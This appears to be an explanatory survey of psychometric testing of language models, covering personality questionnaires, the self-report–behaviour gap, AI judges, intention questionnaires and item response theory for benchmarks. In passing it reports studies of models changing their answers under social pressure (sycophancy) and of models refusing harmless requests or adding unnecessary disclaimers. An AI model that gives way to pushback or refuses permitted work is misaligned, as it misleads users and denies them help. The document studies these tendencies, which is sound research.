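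This explanation is incomplete. Human raters scored 289 of the items on six properties, including inner-life content and social desirability, and together these explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension. The 47.1% figure alone also doesn't prove that models differ from people, because social desirability influences people's answers across different questionnaires too. But the figure does affect how to interpret differences between models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro score very differently on this dimension. If they also score differently on empathy, mindfulness and need for closure, all three results may reflect the same difference, which may be how readily each model talks about itself as if it had experiences.

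### The ontological-error argument

Sühr and colleagues' position paper, which they revised in May 2026, turns findings like these into a general case against human tests for AI. The argument has five steps:

1. A psychological test is an instrument that psychologists have calibrated on a particular population. They chose its items and scoring by fitting a factor model to the answers of, for example, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
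2. A score keeps its meaning in another population only if the factor model also holds there.
3. Language models don't belong to the original population, and the loadings estimated from their answers differ from human ones.
4. The trait itself may not carry over. The Big Five summarise differences in how people think, feel and behave, and those differences arise in creatures with bodies and social lives.
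5. Until someone has validated the measurement for models, a model's score is therefore no evidence of how much of the human trait it has.

Sühr and colleagues call ignoring this an *ontological error*, a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of 0 doesn't mean the robot has died.

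They also explain why a human-looking score is weak evidence that a model has a personality. On a five-point scale, human averages for the Big Five lie between about 2.9 and 3.7, close to the midpoint. Anyone who gives the same answer to every item on a balanced test, where half the items are reverse-scored, also scores at the midpoint. If a model instead scores far from the human average, a researcher can always say that it has an unusual personality. Since hardly any result could count against the claim, no result supports it much.

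The second step is standard psychometrics, and the third has decent support, although much of the evidence depends on how researchers constructed their samples. The heart-rate analogy implies more than the argument establishes, because we know in advance that a robot arm has no pulse, but not that a trained network contains nothing that works like conscientiousness. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that it is impossible to prove that models lack personality. The five steps don't show that a model lacks a human trait, but they do show that inferring one from its score is unjustified, which is enough to reject many published claims.

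### What the critics of the argument get right

A score may be useful even if it doesn't measure a human trait, as in the earlier example of the company that only needs to predict courtesy. Sühr and colleagues accept a version of this for benchmarks, noting that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Didenko and colleagues also judge their value test by whether its ranking is stable. The ranking was stable across English and Russian and across roles, topics and temperatures, although the scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale.

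Ranking models against each other avoids comparing them with people, but it still assumes that the test works the same way for every model. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional questions, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's overall score by training it on legal texts, but it would be odd to say that the model's general intelligence had gone up. A stable ranking on a personality test has the same weakness, because a model that reliably agrees with every statement will also keep its place in the ranking.

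Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that critics hold simulated people to a stricter standard than psychologists apply to real ones. They cite research in which a short Big Five questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultural groups. In data from 12 East Asian and Northern European countries, full invariance on the 120-item IPIP-NEO was hard to reach, though partial adjustments still allowed meaningful comparisons. They argue that factor analysis examines fine detail when the field needs a broader view. They prefer to measure how closely simulated personalities reproduce age-related changes in human traits, and report that the match improves as persona descriptions become more detailed.

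They are right that missing a CFI of 0.95 proves little, since the human samples above miss it too. Zhang and Ma's results also support their view that simulation is improving. But psychologists who find unequal intercepts between two countries drop or adjust the faulty items before comparing averages, or make only the comparisons that the data allow. Some failures in models, such as a main factor made up of reverse-keyed items, are also more basic than those between cultures. And the age curves that Bai and colleagues prefer are made of average scores, which can look right even when the items work differently. It would be fairer to run the same invariance test between two groups of people and between people and models, and compare how many items fail in each case.

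### Building a test for models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new tests for AI by the route psychologists follow for people:

1. Choose a domain of behaviour.
2. Propose a few constructs that might explain how respondents differ in it.
3. Write items for a defined population.
4. Give the items to a sample of that population.
5. Estimate the loadings, check the fit and reliability, revise the items and repeat, confirming the final selection on data held back from the analysis.
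6. Score individual members of the population.
7. Check that the scores predict behaviour.

Researchers who give a chatbot a Big Five test start this process at step 6 and rely on results from steps 1 to 5 that were obtained with people.

They name four problems that researchers have to solve before they can follow these steps for models. Researchers have to decide whether a model counts as an individual, a population or something else. They also have to find constructs that suit models, since anxiety and trust may be meaningless for them, and some differences between models may have no human counterpart. New models may differ from the ones on which researchers calibrated the test, and developers may train on the test's items once those are public.

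The fourth problem is what a representative sample of models would be. A public leaderboard that they cite lists about 4,500 models, but many are adapted versions of a few originals. Survey statisticians have a formula for samples of this kind, which Didenko and colleagues quote. If a sample consists of families with $n$ members each, and the scores of two members of a family correlate at $\rho$, the sample is worth less than its size suggests by a factor of

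$$1 + \rho\,(n - 1).$$

Suppose the 4,500 models came from 30 originals with 150 versions each, and $\rho$ was 0.5. The factor would be 75.5, so the sample would be equivalent to about 60 independent models. Whoever analyzes the sample would still have to decide whether a model that millions of people use should count the same as one that nobody has downloaded. For a regulator, the relevant population is probably the models in public use, while a researcher studying the effects of training might also want the obscure ones.

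Researchers who test models have one advantage over psychologists: they can experiment on the respondent. They can change a model's training data or input, start every test afresh, and check whether the score changes as the theory predicts. If it does, that is direct evidence that the attribute causes the answers, which is very hard to get with people.

The 300-item test mentioned earlier shows how far the procedure can currently go. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) started from 12 tendencies on which AI researchers had already seen models differ, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. The items describe observable habits and avoid the words "I feel". Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, and Contreras weighted the runs so that each model counted equally.

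Five factors emerged from 100 of the items: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for the number of comparisons. Each factor looked nearly the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15 (a congruence of at least 0.957). Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that the models answer consistently. Most factors also remained in a harder test that removed one developer's models at a time, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

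In a strict confirmatory analysis, the test had a CFI of 0.528, lower than GPT-4's on the human BFI-2. A good fit was unlikely with 25 models and 100 items, and Contreras relies on replication instead. But critics who reject human tests for models because of poor fit need another reason to accept this one. The answers also depended on the format. The models' rankings on rating items were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07, and the rating scores mostly failed to match how the models behaved.

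## Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

Contreras found a mismatch between questionnaire scores and behaviour, which is evidence against the hypothesis that what a model says about itself predicts how it will act. Most practical uses of personality tests for models depend on this hypothesis. A questionnaire takes minutes and costs little, while testing behaviour directly requires many realistic tasks and someone to judge the results.

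Even for people the hypothesis holds only loosely. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, take two baselines from research on humans. The correlation between a broad trait, such as extraversion, and one specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. The correlation between a stated intention to do a particular thing and actually doing it is about 0.47. Suppose a company compares two chatbots and picks the one with the higher courtesy score. If scores and behaviour are normally distributed and correlate at $r$, the chance that it has picked the more courteous chatbot is

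$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 66% for 0.47. A coin toss would give 50%.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on whether questionnaire answers predict models' behaviour. They compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour on tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy (giving way to someone else's opinion), honesty and implicit bias. The models' personality profiles were coherent but did not predict their choices. They report that the match with the pattern known from people was close to chance for risk-taking, weak for sycophancy and bias, and most consistent for honesty, especially in larger models.

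The questionnaires and tasks ran in separate sessions, so a model's questionnaire answers were not in its input during the tasks. Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so the failure to predict behaviour could have come from the questionnaire, the separate sessions or the models. Later studies varied these factors one at a time.

### Questionnaire scores and replies to real questions

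*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares how eight open models describe themselves with how likely they are to give certain replies to ordinary users. It uses the Value Portrait dataset, which contains 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing agreeableness, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' agreeableness scores.

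The models did not write anything. The researchers instead computed the probability that each model would produce each reply, and averaged the logarithms in two steps. For a given trait or value, they first averaged over the replies to one query that express it, which gives a number $m_q$ for query $q$. They then averaged these numbers over the $n$ queries that have at least one such reply:

$$L = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}.$$

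Every query counts equally, no matter how many of its replies express the trait. With this method, the researchers also didn't have to judge which values a freely written answer expresses. They then ranked each model's five traits and ten values, once by questionnaire score and once by reply score, and correlated the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
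| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

People's questionnaire scores did predict which of these replies they identified with, so the questionnaires and the replies are at least partly about the same things. The Big Five figures are rough because each averages correlations over only five ranked traits. For Qwen 3 235B, the agreement between questionnaire scores and replies was 0.90 on the 44-item inventory and 0.05 on the 10-item one.

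One possible explanation for why the questionnaires agree with each other much better than with the replies is that models can identify what a questionnaire item measures. When researchers asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value, the models did well on the questionnaires (an average F1 score of 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) and very poorly on the replies (0.09). The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say.

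The trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variance in a model's answers on the original Big Five items and 24% on the rewritten ones. The drop was smaller and less certain on the values questionnaire (53% to 43%). Agreement with the reply scores rose on average with the rewritten items. This is good evidence that obvious wording produces some of the consistency that people take for a stable character.

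The low agreement may also arise because the average probability of replies expressing a trait is a poor measure of that trait. If so, no questionnaire could correlate strongly with it. The probabilities of replies expressing the same trait varied about as widely as those of replies grouped at random. A reply's probability depends on its length, style and topic as well as on the values it expresses. The gap remained after a correction for length, but style and topic are harder to correct for.

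The reply scores do contain some signal, though, because instruction tuning raised and lowered much the same values in the replies of different models. The average cosine similarity between these changes was 0.78, where 1 would mean they were identical in direction. The changes in replies did not resemble the changes in the same models' questionnaire answers, with an average similarity of −0.10 between the two.

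### From statements to situations

A *situational judgement test* describes a situation and scores the action the respondent chooses or recommends. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,262 of these tests, built from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The researchers started with 260 statements and kept the 155 that made sense as advice. For example, they turned a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset into advice to do so. A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one action that followed the advice and one that went against it.

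In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, while all ten human raters preferred to wait.

Three people checked whether each dilemma tested its statement, and Taubenfeld and colleagues kept only the dilemmas that all three approved. To see whether the checkers would notice bad matches, the researchers secretly paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. Without these checks, a questionnaire could seem to predict behaviour poorly only because the dilemmas were unrelated to its items.

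Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words, and another model matched each answer to one of the two actions. For the comparison with self-report, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model's choice reveals little about its tendencies when one action is plainly better.

All the models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale and an even split over a particular set of dilemmas do not mark the same degree of impulsiveness. Stronger evidence is that self-report scores often did not rank the models in the same order as their behaviour did. Within single models, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with a lower chance of following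 it. Taubenfeld and colleagues plot these relationships but do not state a correlation in the text, so it is hard to tell how far the relationships fall below the human baselines.

The models' similarity may explain part of the failure. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, the average agreement never fell below 83%, even on dilemmas that divided people evenly. That leaves only small differences between models for a questionnaire to predict. The instructions required the models to recommend exactly one action, because most of them otherwise said that both were reasonable. The results therefore apply to users who insist on a clear answer. They also cover only advice, and a model that tells people to act on impulse might still be careful when it edits someone's files.

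### Self-description and human ratings

Contreras tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour across models, using human raters and more natural behaviour. The questionnaire had already given consistent results from run to run, and each of its five factors had an alpha of at least 0.93. If the models had described themselves accurately, their scores should have predicted their behaviour well.

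Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the casual style of real users, four for each factor. One is a request for restaurant recommendations that invites a strong opinion without requiring one. Each of the 25 models answered every prompt five times, which gave 2,500 replies. For a sample of 300 replies, 151 people read the whole exchange and rated the model's behaviour on all five factors. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also rated the replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

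| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). At that correlation, the model with the higher self-report score in a pair would also have the higher human rating about 53% of the time.

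The mismatch between models' questionnaire answers and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it two standard deviations below the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it a little below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

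Contreras asked about specific habits and averaged each model's ratings over many replies. Both choices should make prediction easier than it was for the human baseline of 0.20, which relates a broad trait to a single behaviour. So although the upper end of the interval, 0.18, is close to that baseline, it does not show that models' answers predict behaviour almost as well as people's do.

Simple counts gave similar results. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, and self-reported responsiveness at 0.09 with its use of lists and other formatting. The number of refusal phrases was not a useful measure of guardedness, because people had rated the models that used more of them as less guarded.

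### Correcting for noisy ratings

A low correlation can mean that the questionnaire is wrong about behaviour or that the measure of behaviour is noisy. Psychologists separate these with a *correction for attenuation*, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. Like a test score, a model's average rating $Y$ combines a stable part $B$, which is the rating it would get from unlimited raters and replies, with noise $E$. Noise that has nothing to do with the questionnaire score $X$ does not change the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, but it does increase the variance of $Y$. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one by a factor that depends on the reliability of the ratings, $r_{YY}$:

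$$\mathrm{corr}(X, Y) = \sqrt{r_{YY}}\;\mathrm{corr}(X, B).$$

If the questionnaire is noisy too, the factor becomes $\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$. Here it makes little difference because the self-report scores were almost perfectly repeatable.

Contreras estimated $r_{YY}$ by randomly splitting each model's human ratings in two and correlating the halves across models. Since each half contains only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula $2r/(1+r)$ then converts the result to the reliability of the full set. For verbosity the reliability was 0.31. Even a questionnaire that described verbosity perfectly could therefore correlate with the ratings at no more than

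$$\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56.$$

The observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of that ceiling, so the corrected estimate is 0.71. Models may describe their own wordiness fairly well. But their self-reports hardly correlated with word count, so they may only be describing the unrequested additions that people notice.

The correction removes the expected effect of noise, but the estimate is still uncertain. The confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives a range from −0.32 to 1.25, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

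Noise alone does not explain the weak correlations for the other four factors. It limits the correlation for guardedness to a maximum of 0.79, and correcting for it only moves the observed correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. People and AI judges agreed that models differ in guardedness, but the models' self-reports did not reflect those differences. The corrected correlations for all five factors average about 0.15, and most of that comes from verbosity.

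Four prompts per factor may still not bring out much of the relevant behaviour. For instance, a model's guardedness might show when it is asked about medication doses, but hardly at all when it is asked for help with a speech.

### AI judges as the standard of comparison

Many researchers use language models to judge behaviour because human raters are slow and expensive. Using them in place of people would have changed Contreras's conclusion about responsiveness, a broad factor that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings, which looks like respectable predictive validity, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings.

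The judges were not simply bad at the job, since their ratings of responsiveness correlated with people's at 0.59. But two measures can each agree with a third for different reasons. Suppose a single attribute lay behind self-report, judges' ratings and people's ratings, with loadings $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1. The three correlations would then be $ab$, $bc$ and $ac$. Multiplying the first two gives $ab^2c$, which cannot be larger than $ac$. So self-report should correlate with people's ratings at no less than about

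$$0.53 \times 0.59 \approx 0.31.$$

The observed figure of 0.18 is lower. A likely reason is that the judges and the tested models have learned a similar idea of what a good assistant sounds like, and people do not fully share it. Controlling for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies did not remove the link between self-report and the judges' ratings. Using several judges would not remove it either if they had all learned the same idea.

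With only 25 models, this result is a warning more than an established effect. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant ($p = 0.042$, with no correction for multiple tests), and the data do not rule out a single shared attribute. Noise could also explain some of the difference, because the AI judges rated all 2,500 replies and people rated only 300. Correcting the human figure for unreliability raises it from 0.18 to 0.26.

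The risk also depends on how subjective the judge's task is. Deciding whether a reply recommends booking a trip is much less subjective than deciding how responsive the reply is. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a judge only to decide which of two opposite actions a reply recommended, and its decisions matched their own in all 100 cases they checked.

### Asking about intentions

The Theory of Planned Behavior is a psychological account of why people do or do not act on their intentions. It holds that an intention predicts behaviour and depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. Its questionnaire items refer to a specific action and setting, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item would measure whether the respondent is cautious in general.

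Kocielnik and colleagues used four tasks to compare the two kinds of questionnaire in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B.

| Task | What the model does | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | turns over cards that bring rewards or penalties | number of cards turned |
| Sycophancy | answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion, answers again | how often it changes its answer |
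| Honesty | answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice | accuracy and stability of the confidence ratings |
| Implicit bias | sorts words in an association test | strength of stereotyped associations |

Each task had two versions of the intention questionnaire, each about a different policy. Before the sycophancy task, for instance, a model rated either its intention to judge independently or its intention to defer when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each version under 27 combinations of three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts, which gave about 54 observations per model and task. They scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire. They never prompted the model to act consistently with its answers.

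The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in half of the experiment and in separate conversations in the other half. The last column below shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
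| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking tasks, close to the 0.47 found for human intentions. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07.

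The sycophancy results show why a high correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour within one conversation can mislead. After answering questions about independent judgement, the models almost never changed their answer to the dilemma. When the questions and the dilemma were in separate conversations, several of the same models changed their answer 75% to 100% of the time. The questionnaire had evidently altered the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues call this *priming*. The questions and the model's own answers are still in the input when the task begins, and they act as a weak instruction. A safety test that put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation could certify a model as resistant to pressure even though it gives way to most users who push back.

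If self-report and behaviour still agree in separate conversations, the agreement must come from something the conversations share, such as the model's training. Honesty is the best candidate for this kind of agreement, since most of its correlation remained there, but Kocielnik and colleagues call the result provisional. It depends on only a few models, and the two honesty policies are not true opposites, so one of the study's checks cannot be used.

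The relationship for implicit bias also survived, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the models resemble people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and show it more as a result. The scoring allows a simpler explanation. A model's associations hardly changed between settings, so the negative correlation may just mean that models endorse unbiased sorting more strongly than quick, intuitive sorting while their associations remain stereotyped. In either case, someone who relied on the models' questionnaire answers would reach the wrong conclusion about bias.

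The comparison with human research also needs care, because the human correlation of 0.47 is across different people, while the models' 0.40 is across two questionnaire versions and 27 technical settings of the same model. If a model rates the careful policy at 4.5 and the risky one at 2, and then plays carefully every time, the correlation will be close to 1, even though the 54 observations show little more than that the model endorses the policy it follows. That is useful to know, but it does not show that one can rank models by their stated intentions.

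The same feature put the Big Five at a disadvantage. Its items stayed the same whichever policy was being tested, so within one model its scores could vary only with temperature, seed and system prompt. Such small variations would probably predict little even if the Big Five distinguished well between models. Kocielnik and colleagues show that the Big Five scales were about as reliable as they are in people, but their evidence comes mainly from models with assigned personas, which the comparison of questionnaires did not use. It is also unclear how much the theory itself contributed to the result, because the main text links honesty to attitude and risk-taking to perceived control, while the appendix does the reverse.

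Kocielnik and colleagues assigned each model 30 personas and found that its descriptions of itself became more stable from one conversation to the next, but its behaviour in separate conversations still did not reliably match them. The correlation between self-description and behaviour fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty and rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy. No model that had previously failed in separate conversations passed when given personas.

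*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports a similar split. Telling a model to be young or left-wing, for example, shifted its answers to a values questionnaire in roughly the way those groups differ in the European Social Survey (an average cosine similarity of 0.60 on the longer questionnaire). It also shifted the probabilities of the model's replies, but in directions unrelated to the human differences (−0.03). A company that gives its chatbot a cautious character and confirms this with a questionnaire may have changed only how the chatbot describes itself.

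### Instrument, context and model

The studies do not all ask the same question, because their correlations run across different things.

| Study | What varies | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* | traits and values within one model | probabilities of fixed replies |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | models, and statements within one model | recommended actions |
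| Contreras | models | ratings of free replies |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | settings and policies within one model | choices in four tasks |

A questionnaire could succeed at one of these and fail at another. A model might correctly report that it is more careful than bold, and the scores might still be useless for finding the most careful of 25 models. Kocielnik and colleagues say that differences between their models' self-reports correlate with differences in behaviour, and that self-report could therefore help people choose a model. Contreras used human raters and more than twice as many models, and found almost no such relationship outside verbosity. That test is more relevant to someone choosing between models.

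The questionnaires themselves explain part of the gap between answers and behaviour. Obvious wording contributes, as the rewritten items show, and so does the tendency to give socially desirable answers, which obvious wording makes easier. The questionnaires' human vocabulary is probably not the main problem, because the gap remained when Contreras replaced it with descriptions of what chatbots do. Asking about a specific behaviour may help, but the evidence is mixed. Taubenfeld and colleagues derived every dilemma from a statement that the model had rated, and self-report still predicted behaviour poorly. However, their statements were general advice rather than descriptions of what the model would do in a given task.

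Context has the clearest effect, because Kocielnik and colleagues changed it experimentally. Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation eliminated the correlation between answers and behaviour for sycophancy. It also changed the behaviour so much that how a model acted in one arrangement did not help predict how it would act in the other. A questionnaire cannot predict behaviour that unstable unless the test reproduces the conditions of use. Even when behaviour is stable, questionnaires can fail to predict it. People saw consistent differences in guardedness between Contreras's models, but the models' self-reports did not show them.

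The form of the question is also part of the context. A rating scale may prompt a model to answer in a survey-taking style that has little to do with how it writes to a user. That would explain why Contreras's rating items and multiple-choice scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders. If that is the cause, better items on the same kind of scale will not help much.

How well self-report predicts behaviour also depends on the model. Pooled over the tasks, the two correlated at 0.75 within one conversation for Claude Haiku 4.5 but at −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same developer. Qwen3 235B's correlation was 0.72 within one conversation but −0.14 in separate ones, where Haiku's was 0.65. Llama 3.3 70B was the only other model with a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Nobody has shown what Haiku and Llama have in common, so a developer can't assume that a questionnaire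 that worked for one model will work for its successor. The developer would have to check by running the behavioural tests that the questionnaire was meant to replace.

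## Intelligence tests, ability scores and item response theory

An ability test measures a model's behaviour directly, such as whether it solves a puzzle, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's self-descriptions. Researchers have borrowed both human ability tests and the statistics that psychologists use to turn right and wrong answers into an ability score. The statistics have transferred to models much better than the tests.

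### Human tests with right answers

An intelligence battery combines short tests of different abilities. The Wechsler scale compares each person with others of the same age and sets the average IQ at 100. In one of its tests, digit span, the person repeats a string of digits. Most adults manage about seven, because they have to hold the digits in memory. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so it can copy them.

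In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google placed most of the models they tested at or above the 99.5th percentile of human working memory. Models that could read images scored between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles on visual reasoning. A single IQ score that averaged the two would not have described either ability accurately. Developers have since replaced those models, so the visual scores are out of date. The problem with using digit span to test working memory remains, because it comes from the way a model reads its input.

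More recent work borrows the theory behind such batteries but drops the total score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a definition of artificial general intelligence that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This theory puts general ability at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. To meet the definition, a system must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Without a total score, a system's strengths and weaknesses remain visible, but the list of abilities still comes from how people differ.

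Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box, and the tester asks where Sally will look for it when she returns. Children under about four tend to say the box, where the marble is. Older children say the basket, because they can separate what Sally believes from what is true. A correct answer is good evidence of this skill in a young child, who is unlikely to have seen the test before. It is weaker evidence in a language model, which may have seen the story and its answer many times in training.

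Changing the names and objects rules out word-for-word recall, but a model that has only learned the plot will still pass. A stronger alteration changes the correct answer. If the containers are glass jars, Sally can see where the marble is and will look there. Suppose that a system that tracks beliefs and one that repeats the familiar plot both answer the original story correctly 95% of the time. A correct answer then doesn't help identify which system produced it. If the belief-tracker answers the glass-jar version correctly 90% of the time and the other system 10% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the belief-tracker by nine.

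In 2023 the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed tasks that GPT-3.5 had passed in this way, and the model failed the new versions. For example, it predicted that someone looking at a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" would believe the bag held chocolate. Michal Kosinski, whose results Ullman was questioning, later added control stories in which the character's belief is true, and counted a task as solved only if the model got every version right. Under that rule, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

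Neither result applies to the models of 2026. Success on the same stories today would show little, because the altered versions are now public too and may be in the training data. Testers need new alterations and should also give them to people, because a trick question that half of adults miss is a poor test of a machine.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The statistics don't depend on any particular test, so researchers can apply them to questions that were never meant for people. One practical reason to do so is that leaderboards disagree with one another and barely separate the top models, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. Another is that ordinary accuracy gives every question the same weight, including questions that nearly every model gets right and questions with a wrong answer key.

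Item response theory estimates the ability of each respondent and the properties of each item together. In the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))},$$

where $\theta$ is the respondent's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which researchers usually set the average respondent at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. The *information* in an item measures how much its answer narrows down the respondent's ability. In this model it equals $a^2P(1-P)$. The table works through an item with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$.

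| Ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

An item provides the most information when ability equals difficulty, because the outcome is then least predictable. Discrimination matters even more. An item with $a = 0.5$ has a peak information of only 0.0625, so 16 such items are needed to match the peak of one item with $a = 2$.

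The model also changes which answers count. As Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain, the best-fitting ability makes the weighted gaps between actual and expected answers cancel out:

$$\sum_j a_j\,(u_j - P_j) = 0,$$

where $u_j$ is 1 for a correct answer to item $j$ and 0 for a wrong one. When two models take the same items, their answers therefore affect the estimate only through $\sum_j a_j u_j$. Take four items with discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A model that gets only the first two right has a weighted total of 4, and a model that gets only the last two right has a total of 1, although both have an accuracy of 50%. A hard question earns no extra credit for being hard, only for separating strong models from weak ones.

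Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe two models that each answered 83.3% of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common sense, correctly but received ability scores of 1.2 and 0.6. The first had done better on the harder questions, which also separated strong models from weak ones more sharply. Li and colleagues report that 23% to 31% of models move more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, though ten places is a small change among more than 3,000 models. A better argument for using ability is that rankings based on it carry over better from one test to another. Model rankings on college and high-school chemistry correlated at 0.44 when based on accuracy and 0.90 when based on ability.

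### Choosing the next question

Because an item's information depends on the respondent's ability, a test can save questions by adapting as it goes. Suppose every item in a bank has a discrimination of 2, and a correct first answer has moved the estimate of a model's ability to 0.8. An item of difficulty −1 would now provide 0.10 units of information, one of difficulty 1 would provide 0.96, and one of difficulty 2 would provide 0.31. The software asks the question of difficulty 1, updates the estimate and chooses again. The standard error of the estimate is

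$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_n}},$$

so 25 items with one unit of information each bring it down to 0.2, and 100 such items bring it down to 0.1.

To build the ATLAS testing system, Li and colleagues first estimated the properties of the items from the recorded answers of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. They added a third parameter for the chance that a weak model gets an item right, for example by guessing. ATLAS starts each new model at an ability of 0. At each later step, it picks at random among the five most informative items to avoid overusing the same few. It stops when the standard error falls below a set limit, but gives at least 30 items and at most 500.

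On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, ATLAS used an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3. ATLAS selects a different set of items for each model, so there is no single set to publish as a short version of HellaSwag.

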